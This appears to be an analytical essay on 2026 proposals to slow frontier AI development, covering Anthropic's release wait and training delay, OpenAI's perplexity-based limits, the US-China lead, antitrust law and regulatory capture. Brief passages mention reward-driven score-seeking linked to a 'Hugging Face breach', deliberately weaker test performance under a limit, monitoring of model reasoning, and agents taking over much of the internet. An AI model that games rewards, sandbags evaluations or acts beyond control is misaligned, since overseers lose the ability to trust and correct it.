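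Anthropic's wait is 14 days, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. Recent models in Anthropic's Opus series came out 71 days apart on average, so under the longer wait, many models would arrive too late to help with their immediate successors. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if every developer had to. It is not a precise measure because Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

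In the second step, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by then. It said no incident prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

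Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 to 27 points a year, so six weeks of lost progress would be 1.6 to 3.1 points, which could move a company from a tie to second place. But the delay applies only to pretraining, and Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, although share prices move for many reasons.

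### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that all developers agree to limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

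Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

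That number is in the range that worries Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the idea of common limits about a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

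Davidmanheim objects that different companies' scores are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p summed over the whole text is 900 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit based on the score per token would stop Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if everyone used the same text and no model had seen it in training.

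On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, which developers seldom share, and offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. But he objected to using perplexity as a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

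Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, which adds abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. A developer at a perplexity limit could therefore keep advancing by doing more reinforcement learning, just as the superpowers added warheads when a treaty limited their launchers. This might be more dangerous than further pretraining, since rewarding a model for results could encourage the kind of score-seeking that led to the Hugging Face breach. A limit would also give developers near it a reason to make their models look worse in tests, when they normally want them to look as good as possible.

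The larger gaps are in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares OpenAI's title, concludes that the plan amounts to no limits. That conclusion is too harsh if the companies later set the numbers, and Kaplan's reply is a first step toward that.

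### Delays keep the ranking, limits erase it

The proposals also differ in how they would affect a lead. Suppose developer A is 5 points ahead of developer B and both gain 20 points a year. If both stop for six weeks, A is still 5 points ahead. If they instead agree on a limit 5 points above A's current level, to be lifted in a year, A reaches it after three months and B after six, so they are level when it is lifted. A developer in front therefore has reason to prefer equal delays, and one behind to prefer a limit. Tied developers can accept either, which is one practical advantage of parity.

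| Measure | Kind | Does it bind? | Can rivals check it? | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Mutual commitment | Members can leave | Partly | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mutual commitment | No penalty | They can read the policies, not test compliance | Little, since each company sets its own limits |
| Tests of each other's models, 2025 | Mutual act | Completed | Yes | None |
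| Employee statement and September endorsements, 2026 | Statements | No | Nothing to check | None |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Unilateral acts, the second in response to the first | Not toward rivals | They see only what the company lets the evaluator publish | Little |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Mutual commitment | No deadlines | Hardly | Little |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Unilateral act | Anthropic can change it | Only through evaluators | Costs Anthropic a little, and would cost level rivals about the same if all adopted it |
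| Anthropic's training delay | Unilateral act | Anthropic can end it | Only through evaluators | Lets rivals gain |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposal | Not yet | Only with a common test | Would erase leads |

None of the mutual commitments in the table sets a common speed. On November 30, OpenAI was still asking for shared limits, which suggests the companies had not agreed on any.

### How much room China leaves

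In the September essay, Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing by more would let those projects pull ahead.

If American companies lead by L months and advance at a fraction f of the Chinese speed, they stay in front for L/(1 − f) months. In July, Epoch measured a lag of 133 days, or about 4.4 months. At half speed that lead would last almost 9 months, and at 80% speed it would last 22. In both cases, the slowdown would have delayed American progress by a total of 4.4 months when the lead ran out. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, but American companies couldn't gain that much time by themselves unless their real lead were much longer than the measured one.

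His plan therefore depends on lengthening the lead or slowing China as well. He wants to keep export controls on chips, and he proposes several agreements with China, which ABC News lists in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

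Some critics think even a short delay is too much. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued on September 12 that slowing down lets adversaries catch up.

Others reply that the lead isn't fixed. *America First* suggests that a slowdown in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere, presumably because their developers learn from American ones. It also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases more than their internal work. *America First* presents this as speculation, and the second suggestion would defeat the purpose of pacing if the danger comes from internal work.

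*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would set America back perhaps 1 or 2% in the race. That estimate seems reasonable for testing and reporting, but it doesn't cover pacing, since a six-week delay uses up almost a third of a 133-day lead.

A more basic reply is that second place might not be so bad. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model would not necessarily bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. An article in Lawfare likewise criticizes the idea of a race that must be won at all costs. If these critics are right, American companies could slow down by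 more than their lead over China. But the critics would have to persuade the companies, whose behavior depends on what they believe about losing. Parity among the American companies does not relax this constraint.

### What competition law allows

American law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically (per se), such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Shared testing standards and joint safety research would probably come under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay products or train fewer models looks much more like a restriction of output.

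Good intentions are not a reliable defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Europe has similar rules, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

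A company may still slow down alone, or decide for itself to follow a rival that has slowed down. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that would restrain them all. Being limited to these options helps explain why the developers have mostly matched each other's steps in public and appealed to Washington. It also makes parity more important, because in cartel research equality helps coordination most when firms can't negotiate.

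Lawfare has published several proposals for making more cooperation legal. Congress could create a safe harbor for safety work, or copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. None of these proposals would clearly protect a joint pause, which a later Lawfare article treats as the hardest case.

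In the fall of 2026, the companies were still requesting a broader exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request "a ruse" in October. Altman had said in September that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. The five elements of the law that Amodei outlined in November don't include one, and such a law might make one unnecessary for the measures it required. If a statute imposed the same waiting period on every developer, they wouldn't have to agree on it, just as cigarette companies didn't have to agree to stop running commercials once Congress had banned them.

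### Why the talks began in 2026

Parity can't explain the timing by itself. The leading developers had been close since early 2024, and for two years they responded by releasing models faster. First place began to change hands more evenly in June 2026, and when Amodei published his essay in September, the two main indexes ranked different developers first. That may have made the other developers more willing to endorse the essay. But Anthropic first called for a slowdown on June 4, five days before it took the lead from OpenAI in public scores.

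AI that speeds up AI research fits the dates better. Anthropic's June report and the employees' statement were both about it, and Amodei gives it as his first reason for changing his mind, saying that progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer. METR supported him in November when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

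**The Hugging Face breach** is Amodei's second reason. He thinks a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The breach came too late to explain Anthropic's June call, but it probably explains much of the change at OpenAI. Altman, until then a leading advocate of going faster, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

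**Fear of regulation** was also growing. In June, according to Parekh, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. By September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This fits the history of the nuclear power and cigarette industries, where companies restrained themselves under outside pressure.

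The least flattering explanation is that **the leader wants to protect its position**. Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before its June call. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race. But if a slowdown merely froze the ranking, the companies behind would probably reject it, as the Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964. Musk and Hassabis endorsed it, although endorsing an essay committed them to nothing. Anthropic's training delay also fits this explanation badly, because a delay by the leader alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic announced the delay after its listing, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

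The first two months of talks had several causes, which can't be separated cleanly from the public record. Most plausibly, new evidence of danger and the threat of regulation started the talks, while parity influenced their form. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms at parity race when the risk is low and become able to coordinate their pace once it passes a certain point. A rise in perceived risk in the summer of 2026 would have made such coordination possible for developers who had been level for some time. Parity would also explain why Anthropic's unilateral steps were small and came with requests for rules that bind everyone, since a company with a two-year lead could have adopted the 90-day wait immediately.

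### The charge of regulatory capture

On the evening of September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the whole campaign was an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by demanding rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

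The companies partly pass that test. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic adopted its wait and its delay before any law required them. These steps are modest, but a company interested only in handicapping its rivals would not have slowed itself down.

The details of Amodei's proposed law also count against the charge. A company seeking capture would normally want one lenient federal rule that replaced stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be able to exceed the federal standard in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points.

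Still, a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford in-office evaluators and testing by licensed organizations more easily than a new company can. A rule can make AI safer and also protect established companies, as limits on CFCs may have protected DuPont. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, because Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. For shared limits on capability, the answer will depend largely on who sets the first limit and who checks it, and OpenAI has left both questions open.
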